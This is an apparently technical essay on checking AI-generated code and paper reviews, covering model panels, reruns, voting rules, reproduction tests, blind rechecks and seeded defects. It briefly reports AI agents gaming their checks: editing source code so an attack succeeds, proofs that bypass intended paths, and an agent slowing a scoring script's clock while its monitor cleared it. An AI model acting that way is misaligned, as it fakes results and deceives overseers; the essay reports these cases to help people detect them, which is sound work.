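Human reviewers make mistakes, so their reviews are an imperfect standard. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out valid points that the human reviewers didn't raise. In the study of Nature-family papers from the first section, 81.8% of the points no human raised were correct. So the models probably add more to a list of criticisms than these results suggest, but a score they agree on is less trustworthy than it seems.

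Letting sessions comment on one another's work doesn't always bring their results closer together. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), coding agents tested the same six hypotheses, then revised their analyses after a round of AI review. Although 42% of them switched measures, the spread of their results stayed almost the same. Agents who see one another's conclusions may also converge for the wrong reasons, according to the paper. This is another reason to keep verdicts private until every session has written its own.

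But models may disagree simply because they have different standards, so disagreement isn't proof of independent judgement. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review the same 200 papers, all already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all 200. A reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict adds no information to a vote and only changes how many of the others have to object before a paper fails.

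### Rerunning one model

Running one model many times is cheaper than assembling a panel, and people often treat agreement between the runs as a sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea on 265,000 answers from three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, running each of their assigned questions 50 times. The questions came from a graduate-level multiple-choice science test and a school mathematics competition.

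Answers with more agreement were right more often, but the relationship was weak. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, raising the chance of a right answer from 58% to 72%.

Ding also ran a small check on newer models, with 48 science questions and 10 runs each. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. In both families, the model whose runs agreed most often was not the most accurate.

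One reason is that a model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to the question. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement had come from a preference for certain positions in the list. In a code review, the orchestrator could vary the order of the files between reruns. If the verdict changes with the order, agreement between runs that all used one order is very weak evidence that the verdict is right.

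The data have some weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers to a question mix several people's prompts and are not pure reruns of one prompt, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out in its reanalysis. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. Ding also tested no code.

Agreement is more useful for saving money. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the runs agreed cut the average number of runs from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. So if the first few reruns return the same verdict, more reruns will probably return it too, whether or not it is right.

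### The case for panels

People who use panels for code review tend to be more positive about them. *The Star Chamber* (2026), a Mozilla.ai blog post, describes a tool that sends the same code to several companies' models and sorts their findings by how many models reported them. "Consensus" issues come from every model, "majority" issues from at least two, and "individual" observations from one. In the developer's experience, consensus issues are almost always worth fixing, but the most valuable insight sometimes comes from a single model.

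When the developer ran the tool on its own code, the three models agreed on three medium-severity issues. The only high-severity issue in the published tables, a risk of loading malicious packages, was in the majority tier because one model had missed it. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how much a problem matters. The tool also has a debate mode in which models read anonymous summaries of one another's reviews. The developer thinks good arguments lead the models to change their verdicts, but the post includes no measurements, and the results from paper reviews suggest that the models change them for worse reasons.

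*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports measurements from one software team that sent its code reviews to several models over about two months. In 18 reviews with 154 confirmed defects, none of the eight model versions found more than about 64% of the defects in the code it reviewed. Of the 154 defects, 87 were each found by only one model.

Stone also estimates that one company's models found 33.6% of the defects on average and two companies' models found 57.1%. This exaggerates the benefit of a second company because each piece of code went to only two to four models, and the estimate counts models as missing defects in code they never saw. It is fairer to compare two models on code they both reviewed. In such code, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max together found 67 confirmed defects, 30 of which both models reported. They averaged about 48 each, so adding the second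 model increased the total by almost 40%.

A 40% increase is worth paying for in many reviews, but the study has limitations. The list of confirmed defects consists almost entirely of what the models found, so it leaves out anything they all missed. A Claude model drafted the list and was also one of the reviewers, although a person checked its work. Stone had no repeated runs of one model on the same code, so the study can't show that a second model finds more than a second run would. Farrag's experiment suggests a second model might find more, since three runs with identical instructions found only four percentage points more than one run did.

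The apparent conflict between Stone's results and Kohli's may come from the difference in their tasks. Kohli's judges all answered the same question about the same item. A code reviewer also has to decide where to look, and two models that look in different places will report different bugs even if they would judge any given line identically. If so, several models are worth using to search for defects, but their agreement on a particular finding is weaker evidence than it appears.

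### Any session, a majority or all

The choice of voting rule trades missed defects against false findings. Suppose three sessions review every unit in the 1,000-unit example, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The orchestrator can report a defect if any session found it, if at least two did, or only if all three did. With independent errors, the results would be:

| Rule | Real defects reported (of 20) | False findings | Precision |
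|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Any of three | 20 | 140 | 13% |
| At least two of three | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| All three | 15 | 0 | 99% |

A majority vote here finds more defects than a single session and removes most of the false findings, but this depends on the sessions making different mistakes. Suppose that the sessions return identical verdicts on 40% of units and err independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4, close to what Kohli measured.

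| Rule | Real defects reported (of 20) | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Any of three | 19 | 103 | 16% |
| At least two of three | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| All three | 16 | 20 | 45% |

A majority vote still halves the number of false findings, but more than half of what it reports is now wrong. Requiring all three sessions to agree loses three more real defects and hardly improves precision. All the sessions share about 20 of the false findings, so no voting rule can remove them. This model of correlation is harsh, and in practice requiring unanimity will often help more, as it did in Kohli's data.

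The tables also assume that every defect is equally easy to find. A majority vote is more likely than a single session to report a defect only if each session has a better than even chance of catching it, so voting favours obvious defects. In Stone's data, requiring two models to report a defect would have discarded 87 of the 154 confirmed defects.

The votes also have to concern the same finding. Two sessions that flag `orders.ts` for different reasons don't support each other, but an orchestrator that counts votes per file will wrongly count them as agreeing. Mozilla.ai's tool avoids this by having each model return the file, line and category of every issue, so a program can match them.

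If someone can test each finding with little effort, it makes sense to keep every finding that any session reports. If the verdict triggers an automatic action, such as blocking a code change, a majority rule is safer.

### A bug that 8 runs in 100 found

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes a test that shows how badly a majority vote can fail. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. Under certain conditions, the login code frees memory that other code can still use, which may let an attacker take control of the machine. To see whether OpenAI's o3 model could also find the flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for this type of bug, and ran the same request 100 times.

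Heelan counted 8 runs that found the flaw, 66 that concluded there was no bug, and 28 that reported a false one. These add up to 102 rather than 100, so at least one figure is slightly off, but not by enough to affect the argument. A majority vote would have declared the code safe, and most of the runs that did report a bug were wrong.

Keeping every finding instead means that only one run has to find the flaw. If each run has an 8% chance of finding it, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is 0.92 to the power *n*. That falls below 10% at 28 runs, which gives a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Those runs would also produce about 8 false reports, which is worth accepting to find a serious flaw in the Linux kernel.

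The orchestrator could compromise by keeping only findings that at least two runs report. It would then need 48 runs for the same 90% chance. The two-run rule helps if the real finding recurs and the false ones are all different, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, the orchestrator will keep that false finding too.

The figure of 28 runs is rough, because 8 successes in 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, which gives a range of 15 to 55 runs. The rate also depends on how much code the session has to read. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, only 1 run in 100 found the flaw. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding the flaw would take 230 runs. Heelan estimated about 50 false reports for each real one, so people would also have to test more than a hundred false reports. Dividing the code into smaller parts would have taken much less work than adding runs.

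One report from the longer version described a similar flaw in the code for logging off, which Heelan had not known about and which turned out to be real. Any vote would have discarded this finding. The same report also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. Heelan then reread the earlier reports and found that some proposed the same inadequate fix, while others described the problem with it. An orchestrator that merges duplicate findings should therefore keep the reasoning from each copy, since one may contain a better explanation or repair.

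Heelan knew that the first flaw existed, but someone running an ordinary review doesn't know what is there to find. If 28 runs report nothing, the code may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that each run has a 1% chance of noticing. A set of 28 runs would miss such a flaw about three times out of four. Newer models would probably find this particular flaw far more often than o3 did, but they will find harder flaws only occasionally, and the same arithmetic will apply.

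### Looking at where the reasoning splits

Sessions often disagree about whether a finding is real. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of three LLM judges agreed closely when they checked whether a review had mentioned a known planted error, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When they judged, without an answer key, whether other criticisms were valid, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. An orchestrator merging findings usually has to judge validity without an answer key too.

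Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose examining the disagreement instead of counting votes. Their system, AgentAuditor, works in four steps:

1. It breaks each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the agents' reasoning forms a tree with a branch wherever they diverge.
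3. At each branch, another model reads the reasoning up to that point and the next few steps on each side, and picks the side with better support.
4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer.

On four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, AgentAuditor answered correctly about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. A model acting as an ordinary judge did about as well as the vote. AgentAuditor's advantage was largest when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. A majority vote by definition gets all such cases wrong, while AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65% of them on one mathematics test and 82% on another.

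These gains are modest, and they come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The judging model can also favor a branch because more agents took it. Yang, Li and colleagues had to train theirs to ignore how many agents had taken each branch. An orchestrator can get the same protection more simply by not showing the judge the vote counts.

The idea suits code review well, because a person or program can often check the point on which two sessions diverge. Suppose one session reports that line 88 of `orders.ts` deletes orders without a login check, and two others clear the file. A majority vote would drop the finding. Comparing the reasoning might show that all three sessions read line 88 the same way, but the two that cleared the file assumed the router checks for a login. Reading the router's code would settle the question, regardless of the vote.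 But if all three sessions had made that assumption, their reasoning would not diverge, and the orchestrator would have no reason to open the router.

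## Testing a finding against evidence

Most findings allow a direct test, such as reading the router's code to settle the question about line 88. The tests differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to begin with the cheap ones and keep the expensive ones for whatever is left:

1. The session restates its finding as a claim that could turn out false.
2. A program confirms that the cited files, lines and quotations exist.
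3. A session or program runs something that would give a different result if the claim were wrong.
4. A fresh session judges the same evidence without seeing the first verdict.
5. Another session tries to refute the finding.
6. A person decides what remains.

The order can change. If a realistic test environment takes a week to build, it is cheaper to ask fresh sessions first.

### A claim that could turn out false

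The finding "Line 88 of `orders.ts` may be missing a login check" is hard to test because no result would contradict "may". A testable version includes a place, an action and a result: "If someone who isn't logged in asks the running application to delete order 17, line 88 deletes it." If the claim is wrong, the server will refuse the request and order 17 will still be in the database.

This claim has two parts: the code at line 88 has no check of its own, and a request can reach it without passing a check elsewhere. Cloudflare found that models reason better when it asks them separately whether code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug. Jones and colleagues order the fields in the output form to enforce Cloudflare's rule about naming the attacker first.

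A session can also restate its finding as something true but trivial. Jones and colleagues have seen sessions report a critical vulnerability when their tests showed only that `exec()`, a function for running commands, runs commands. Someone should compare the restated claim with the original finding and ask whether the restated claim would matter if true.

### Checking that the cited evidence exists

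A program can open each cited file and compare the quoted text with the cited line. Jones and colleagues do this with ordinary code rather than a model, and also confirm that the proposed test and fix are valid code. The check takes almost no compute. It should use the version of the file that the session read, because line numbers shift. For papers, it should ignore line breaks and hyphens, or it will reject accurate quotations.

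Identifiers need the same check. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined the test scripts that accompany research on finding vulnerabilities with LLMs. In 58 of 102 cases, the script contained a CVE number (a vulnerability's ID in the public catalogue) that differed from its declared target's. Some of these mismatches may be harmless copying errors, but a program can find them all by comparing the two numbers.

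This step catches only invented or outdated evidence. In the ImageMagick example from the first section, lines 2770, 2785 and 2831 all exist, but the session's verdict was wrong.

### A test that fails before the fix and passes after it

For line 88, a session can write a test that sends a request to delete order 17 without logging in and passes only if the application refuses. The test should fail on the current code, because the application deletes the order. The session then adds the missing login check and runs the test again. If the test now passes, the login check is the reason, since nothing else changed.

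A test that fails in both runs may be broken, for example because it contacts a server that isn't running. A test that passes in both runs gives no evidence of a defect, perhaps because it passes whatever the code does.

A test can go from failing to passing even when the fix is wrong. A "fix" that stopped everyone from deleting orders would have this effect, so a second test should check that a logged-in user can still delete an order. Jones and colleagues warn that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while quietly breaking an unrelated feature. Their system blocks a fix if the test still fails or if it detects that something else has broken, and a person reviews every fix before it goes in.

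### A reproducing input and a memory-error detector

In languages such as C and C++, a program can read or write the wrong part of memory without any visible sign. A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to memory accesses when a developer builds the program. It stops the program with an error report if the program touches memory outside the block it reserved, or memory it has already freed. The session then has to find an input that triggers such a report, and how sure the session sounds has no effect on whether the detector produces one.

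Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes several such inputs for the Firefox browser. In one, a web page creates a table cell that spans all the remaining rows, then adds more than 65,535 rows. The value overflows because Firefox had set aside only 16 bits for it, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs, had missed this flaw for years.

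Mozilla's earlier audits, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false findings to be practical on a large scale. Its current system writes and runs test cases, and drops suspicions that it can't reproduce. With Claude Mythos Preview, the system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The models also improved greatly in the meantime, so the test cases aren't the only reason for the better results.

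A crash proves there is a memory error, but it may be a different error from the one the session described. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports inputs that still crashed a program after its developers had patched the vulnerability. Either the patch was incomplete or the input had triggered another bug. Both are worth knowing about, but an orchestrator shouldn't count the crash as confirmation of the original finding until someone has worked out which bug caused it.

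### A machine-checked proof

A proof can show that a property holds for every input, while a test checks only one. The property might be that a request without a valid login never changes the stored orders. Someone writes this property in a formal language, a person or a model writes a proof of it, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author is.

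Proofs are especially useful for "nothing wrong" verdicts. Reproducing a defect can confirm it, but failing to reproduce one doesn't show that the code is sound.

The checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person has to read the statement and its assumptions, though not the proof itself. A proof about line 88 might assume that every request has a logged-in user attached, which is what's in doubt. Or it might cover the function that deletes one order but omit another function that deletes orders in bulk.

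### Reproducing the 67 findings

Suppose sessions try to reproduce all 67 findings from the 1,000-unit example and succeed with 80% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Reproduced | 14.4 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Not reproduced | 3.6 | 48.0 | 7% |

Reproducing a finding multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.80/0.02, or 40, compared with 1.06 for confident wording in the earlier example. Most of the gain comes from how few false findings reproduce, which is 2% here. If 10% of them did, precision would be 75%.

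The drawback is that about 4 of the 18 real findings remain unresolved, along with 48 false ones. A real defect may go unconfirmed because the session lacked the right operating system or because the defect depends on split-second timing. Jones and colleagues write that they treat a finding without a working test as fake, but it is safer to put such findings in their system's category for manual reproduction.

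Some real flaws never cause a crash. In one of the Firefox reports that Mozilla published, an attacker who had already taken over a web page process could make the browser's more privileged main process open any image the attacker chose. This would be dangerous only if the code that reads images also had a flaw. A rule requiring a memory error would have excluded this report.

### Reproductions that prove nothing

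A session can cheat when it tests its own finding. Jones and colleagues have seen agents edit the source code so that their attack works, then report the bug they created. *SmartPoC* (2025), which tests bug reports about smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), warns of proofs that redefine key functions or bypass the intended path. The usual protection is to run the test on a clean copy of the code that the session can't change.

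Mozilla allows one exception. The model may alter Firefox's code for attacks that start from a compromised web page process, provided the altered code runs only in that process. This is reasonable because such an attacker would control that process anyway. The general rule is that a session may change only what the attacker controls.

The environment can also be wrong. A test for line 88 might bypass the router and call the delete function directly. The order would then disappear even if the router blocks such requests in the real application. The test server might also have logins switched off for convenience. *Antiproof* (2026), which describes a system for finding and proving vulnerabilities, reports that automatic validation needs an environment that accurately simulates the target, and that the system's developers still review the environments and success checks by hand.

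Success checks need close attention because they can be unreliable. *From Runnable to Verifiable* distinguishes three levels: a script that finishes, a script that produces a signal such as a crash or a success message, and a verified reproduction. Of the 18 research systems tried, 11 completed their workflow, some only after small repairs. The success checks built into the published scripts had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%. Applied to the 67 findings, checks with those rates would pass about 11 real ones and 27 false ones. Precision would be 29%, barely above the 27% before testing.

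The orchestrator can expose a bad test with a control run, which applies the same test to code known not to have the defect. If the test reports the defect there too, it is worthless. In the same study, 7 of 19 controls gave a false positive.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, received a report, produced with Anthropic's Mythos model, on 178,000 lines of curl's code. As Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives.

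According to the report's note on method, the main session had re-verified every finding by inspecting the source code. That amounts to rereading the same material, so "confirmed" meant only that the model had reached the same verdict again.

Running tests might not have helped with the three false findings. They described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the behaviour was presumably real and a test could have reproduced it. The mistake was to call it a vulnerability. To catch that kind of mistake, someone has to check the documentation to see whether the behaviour is expected.

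The report also described about twenty bugs without classifying them as vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were false. So the errors were concentrated in the most serious category, which fits the earlier conjecture that ranking by severity can push false findings to the top. Five findings are too few to show a pattern.

False reports take up a lot of maintainers' time. Mozilla points out that responding to a report takes much more time and money than prompting a model to find a "problem". In January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, because it received so many worthless AI-generated reports. By May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the incoming reports as high quality, and AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl in less than a year.

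Accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to send its findings more slowly because they need more time to fix them.

### How often findings turn out to be real

Figures from companies and researchers suggest that precision has risen a great deal since sessions began testing their findings, but they don't show how much of the rise is due to testing.

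*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (September 2025), by the code-analysis company Semgrep, gives a baseline for how often these tools' findings are real. Semgrep had both tools search 11 open-source Python applications, and its researchers checked more than 400 findings by hand. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but these made up only 14% of its findings.

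In May 2026, Anthropic reported on vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found in open-source projects and rated high or critical. Security researchers, nearly all from six independent firms, assessed 1,752 of them, reproducing each issue and rating its severity again. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. Of the rest, 165 were false and 493 were real but overrated. The model was therefore much better at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity.

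Precision is higher still for findings that pass an automatic test. When *SmartPoC* confirmed a smart contract bug by running an attack and checking the result, experts agreed in 98.3% of cases on one dataset and 98.7% on another. The second dataset came from expert audit reports, which were presumably mostly right already, so even a weaker test might have scored well on it.

Jones and colleagues publish counts for each stage at Cloudflare. Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 (58%) survived validation. Findings from another system brought the pool to 13,841. Of these, 5,442 were duplicates and 1,154 were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for engineers to fix. These counts don't measure how often each stage was right to remove a finding. The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which they attribute to sessions receiving better background information,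 but the rate would also fall if the validator had become too lenient.

OpenAI's security product tests likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment before showing them to anyone, according to *Codex Security*. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial period, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether the false positive rate fell from 80% to under 40% or from 10% to under 5%.

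A better comparison would take one set of findings, have people label each as real or false, and record which ones reproduced. None of these figures comes from such a comparison, so the 80% and 2% in the worked example are still assumptions that need testing in each review.

### Blind rechecks

If nobody could reproduce a finding, the orchestrator can send it to a *blind recheck*, in which a fresh session sees the evidence but not the first verdict or its reasoning. It might ask, "Can an unauthenticated request reach line 88?" Even this question hints at a problem there. Asking about several functions, including some that no session flagged, weakens the hint.

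Hiding the first verdict matters because judges tend to follow it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had LLM judges score answers from 0 to 5. Some were also shown a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seeing that score shifted the judges' average toward it, though independent judges would have given the same average either way.

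In a similar experiment on code, Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). The labels influenced all eight models. They mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and had less effect on how well it told vulnerable code from sound code. A checker that knows the first verdict will therefore tend to agree with it whether or not that verdict is right, as METR's second analyst may have done.

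Just opening a new session helps less than one might expect. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for planted errors in synthetic documents. A second review worked better in a fresh session than in the same one, and this held across repeated runs. But a single review in a fresh session was hardly better than one in the conversation that had produced the document. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and reported F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. These sessions searched whole documents for errors, so the results apply only loosely to a session that judges one finding.

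A blind session may also miss something the first session noticed. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) addresses this in a study of matching patients to clinical trials. Reviewers first gave a verdict blind. If it differed from the reference verdict, they read the reasoning behind the reference and chose to revise their verdict, keep it or mark the case as ambiguous. Their instructions said keeping it was acceptable. An orchestrator can follow the same procedure, as long as it saves the blind verdict before revealing anything.

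In the worked example, 52 findings were left, about 4 of them real. Suppose the blind recheck supports 3 of the 4 real ones and 5 of the 48 false ones. A person then has 8 findings to examine instead of 52, but misses one real defect. But sessions often share errors. If the recheck supported half of the false findings instead, the person would have 27 to examine.

### Asking a session to refute the finding

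A refuter, unlike a blind checker, sees the finding and tries to show it is wrong. Cloudflare gives this job to an agent with different instructions and a different model, and doesn't let it report findings of its own. Cloudflare says this works far better than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures for the comparison.

The exchange should be short. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested reviews in which the reviewer could ask questions, receive answers and review again. Across 30 documents with 150 planted errors, the extra rounds raised recall by 8 percentage points, but the average number of false findings rose from 5.2 to 8.5 and precision fell from 30% to 20%. Song attributes this to reviewers inventing problems once they had run out of real ones, and criticising the conversation instead of the document. A further review that didn't include the earlier exchange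 did worst, so repetition alone seems to do harm when a session is free to add findings.

A refuter can also wrongly dismiss a real defect. Failing to find a way to trigger the defect doesn't refute it, so the orchestrator can require the refuter to name the line that prevents the fault and describe how the program gets there. In the ImageMagick case, "the function frees this memory at line 2831" would have sounded like a good refutation. Having to describe the path would have exposed the mistake, because the program returns at line 2785, before reaching that line.

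*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter false alarms, points out that an agent can be right to reject the stated reason for an alarm while the same code contains a different security flaw. The refuter's form should therefore have separate answers for "this explanation is wrong" and "this code is sound".

### When the first session's reasoning persuades the checker

A checker that reads the first session's reasoning may judge how well it is written instead of whether it is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured this effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked models to judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that had led to them. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. The percentages below are recalculated from the published results.

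| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weakest judge accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to catch most of the wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the right ones, probably because a small model can reach a right answer through poor reasoning. In a review, a checker like this would reject real defects that the first session had explained badly.

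When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers than it did without that reasoning. So a well-written argument can mislead even strong judges.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%.

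The judges had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and newer models may do better. But Anthropic's monitor flagged far more actions once researchers removed the agent's reasoning, which suggests that the problem persists. A checker should see the claim, the location and the evidence first, and the reasoning only after it has recorded its own verdict.

### Checking findings about papers

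A paper or transcript contains little that can be run, so the checker tests a finding by going back to the source. Suppose a session's finding is that a paper's abstract gives a 40% reduction in errors while its results table gives 25%. The checker has to read both the abstract and the table and confirm that the two numbers measure the same thing.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model compared each claim in an answer with passages retrieved from medical guidelines. GPT-5.4 then repeated 906 of these checks with the same instructions and passages. Repeating a check this way can reveal a misreading, but if the search missed the decisive passage, neither model would have seen it.

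The researchers therefore also gave a clinical expert 100 claims that the first model had accepted. These were all 11 that GPT-5.4 had rejected from its sample of 300, plus 89 chosen at random from the rest. The expert judged only whether each claim was clinically correct, without seeing either model's verdict. This check can find errors that both models missed.

The answer key can also be wrong. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) notes that regrading a review with the same rubric can't show whether the rubric's reference answers reflect a correct reading of the paper. It gave three other models the paper's pages and 44 disputed or otherwise informative cases. At least one model called the reference answer ambiguous in 8 of the cases, and those 8 go to a person first.

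Recomputing numbers takes less work. A session can add up the groups in a table or recalculate a percentage from its counts. These checks, like the sum that exposed the miscount in Heelan's runs, can show that a number is wrong but not which one. If the data and code are public, a session can rerun the whole analysis, but the rerun will repeat any mistake in the code.

### Tracing a claim to the logged action

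For transcripts, the checker should trace each claim to an action in the log and to the output that followed. To confirm "The agent deleted the backup," the checker needs to find a delete command and a result showing that the backup is gone. The agent's own statement isn't enough. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges can accept an agent's account of its progress even when the recorded actions contradict it.

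Tracing fails when the log is incomplete, because an action missing from the log may still have happened. Tracing also can't establish motive. The claim "the agent tried to deceive its reviewers" is easier to check if it is reworded as "the agent described the change as a bug fix, although the change also sent out passwords". A person can compare the description with the change and then decide whether to call it deception.

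### What reaches a person

In the worked example, 15 findings reproduced and the blind recheck supported another 8. A person has 23 findings to examine instead of 67, and about 17 of the 23 are real.

Each finding should include the restated claim, the exact location, the test and its output, and any objection the refuter raised. The first session's reasoning should come last, since people can find it persuasive too. Similarly, each comment from Anthropic's Code Review has a collapsed section explaining why the system flagged the code and how it verified the problem.

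## Measuring the review's own error rate, including what it missed

A person can test a finding by trying to reproduce it, but a "nothing wrong" verdict contains nothing to reproduce. Even a detailed one can be false. METR (2025) gives an example from MALT, its collection of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts. An agent had to make a program run faster, and part of its solution made the scoring script's clock run a thousand times slower. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the agent had worked "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment".

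Fully checking a clearance requires redoing the work. But reviewers can estimate how often a review's clearances are wrong, much as METR used message tracing to estimate how many transcripts it was missing.

### Six pull requests with known bugs

One way to measure a review's error rate, including what it missed, is to run it on material with known bugs. In 2026, the technology chief of a financial software startup, who writes as darklyenergized, tried this and described it in *Leaning Into Uncertainty on Code Reviews*. Google was about to shut down the free version of its Gemini Code Assist reviewer, and the developer hoped to replace it with a model running on a local computer.

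The test set was six real pull requests from the company, each with a bug that a later fix had confirmed. A local model with 35 billion parameters reviewed the changed lines of each one three times and caught nothing in 18 attempts. It returned clean "pass" verdicts, even on a change that would charge customers twice and another that dropped the last day of a date range.

The problem was probably missing information as much as a weak model. A leading cloud model that also saw only the changed lines caught 0 to 2 of 18, depending on its settings, and 5 of 18 when it could read the whole repository.

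This is a small case report. Three runs on the same six bugs are closer to six observations than to 18, and a reviewer that catches 39% of such bugs would miss all six about one time in 20. The bugs also came from one company, and one person chose them. A later version of the system found two real bugs that weren't on the list, so the labels were incomplete.

While building that later version, the developer's coding agents found a flaw that would make any error rate meaningless. If the session that judged the findings never ran, the system showed the same green result as if that session had cleared every finding. Including a few known bugs in every review would expose this, since a review that catches none of them may not have run.

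### Seeded defects

Someone without a set of known defects can plant some. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 units plants 20 defects and the review catches 18. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few planted defects the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The review also reported 18 real defects. It missed about one real defect if its sensitivity is 97%, and about eight if it is 70%. Planting 200 defects and catching 180 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%.

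The planted faults should go into copies of ordinary units, mixed in with the rest, and the sessions should get their usual instructions. Someone has to keep the list of planted faults where no session can open it, and remove the faults afterwards.

A seed should count as caught only if the finding describes the planted fault. Otherwise, a reviewer that flags almost everything will "catch" almost every seed. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models judge short pieces of Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits, and checked their explanations as well as their verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

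An LLM can do this matching reasonably well because it only has to compare a finding with a fixed answer. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted four defects in each run of a multi-agent review and used the same small model to score every run, to keep the scoring consistent.

Sensitivity can also differ widely between kinds of defect, which a single figure doesn't show. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an LLM reviewer caught 11 of 27 defects (41%) planted in medical manuscripts. It caught 5 of 6 errors in naming reporting guidelines, but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions and 1 of 5 faults in generated code. With a different mix of planted defects, the same reviewer could have scored anywhere from about 10% to over 80%. The mix should therefore resemble the defects the owner expects or fears, and the results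 should list each kind separately.

### Planted faults are easier to find

Mahmud also measured how much better reviewers do on planted bugs than on real ones. Each of 42 circuit designs had one version with a real bug, written by an AI code generator, and another with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at about the same rate in both tests, so the planted bugs inflated only the estimate of sensitivity.

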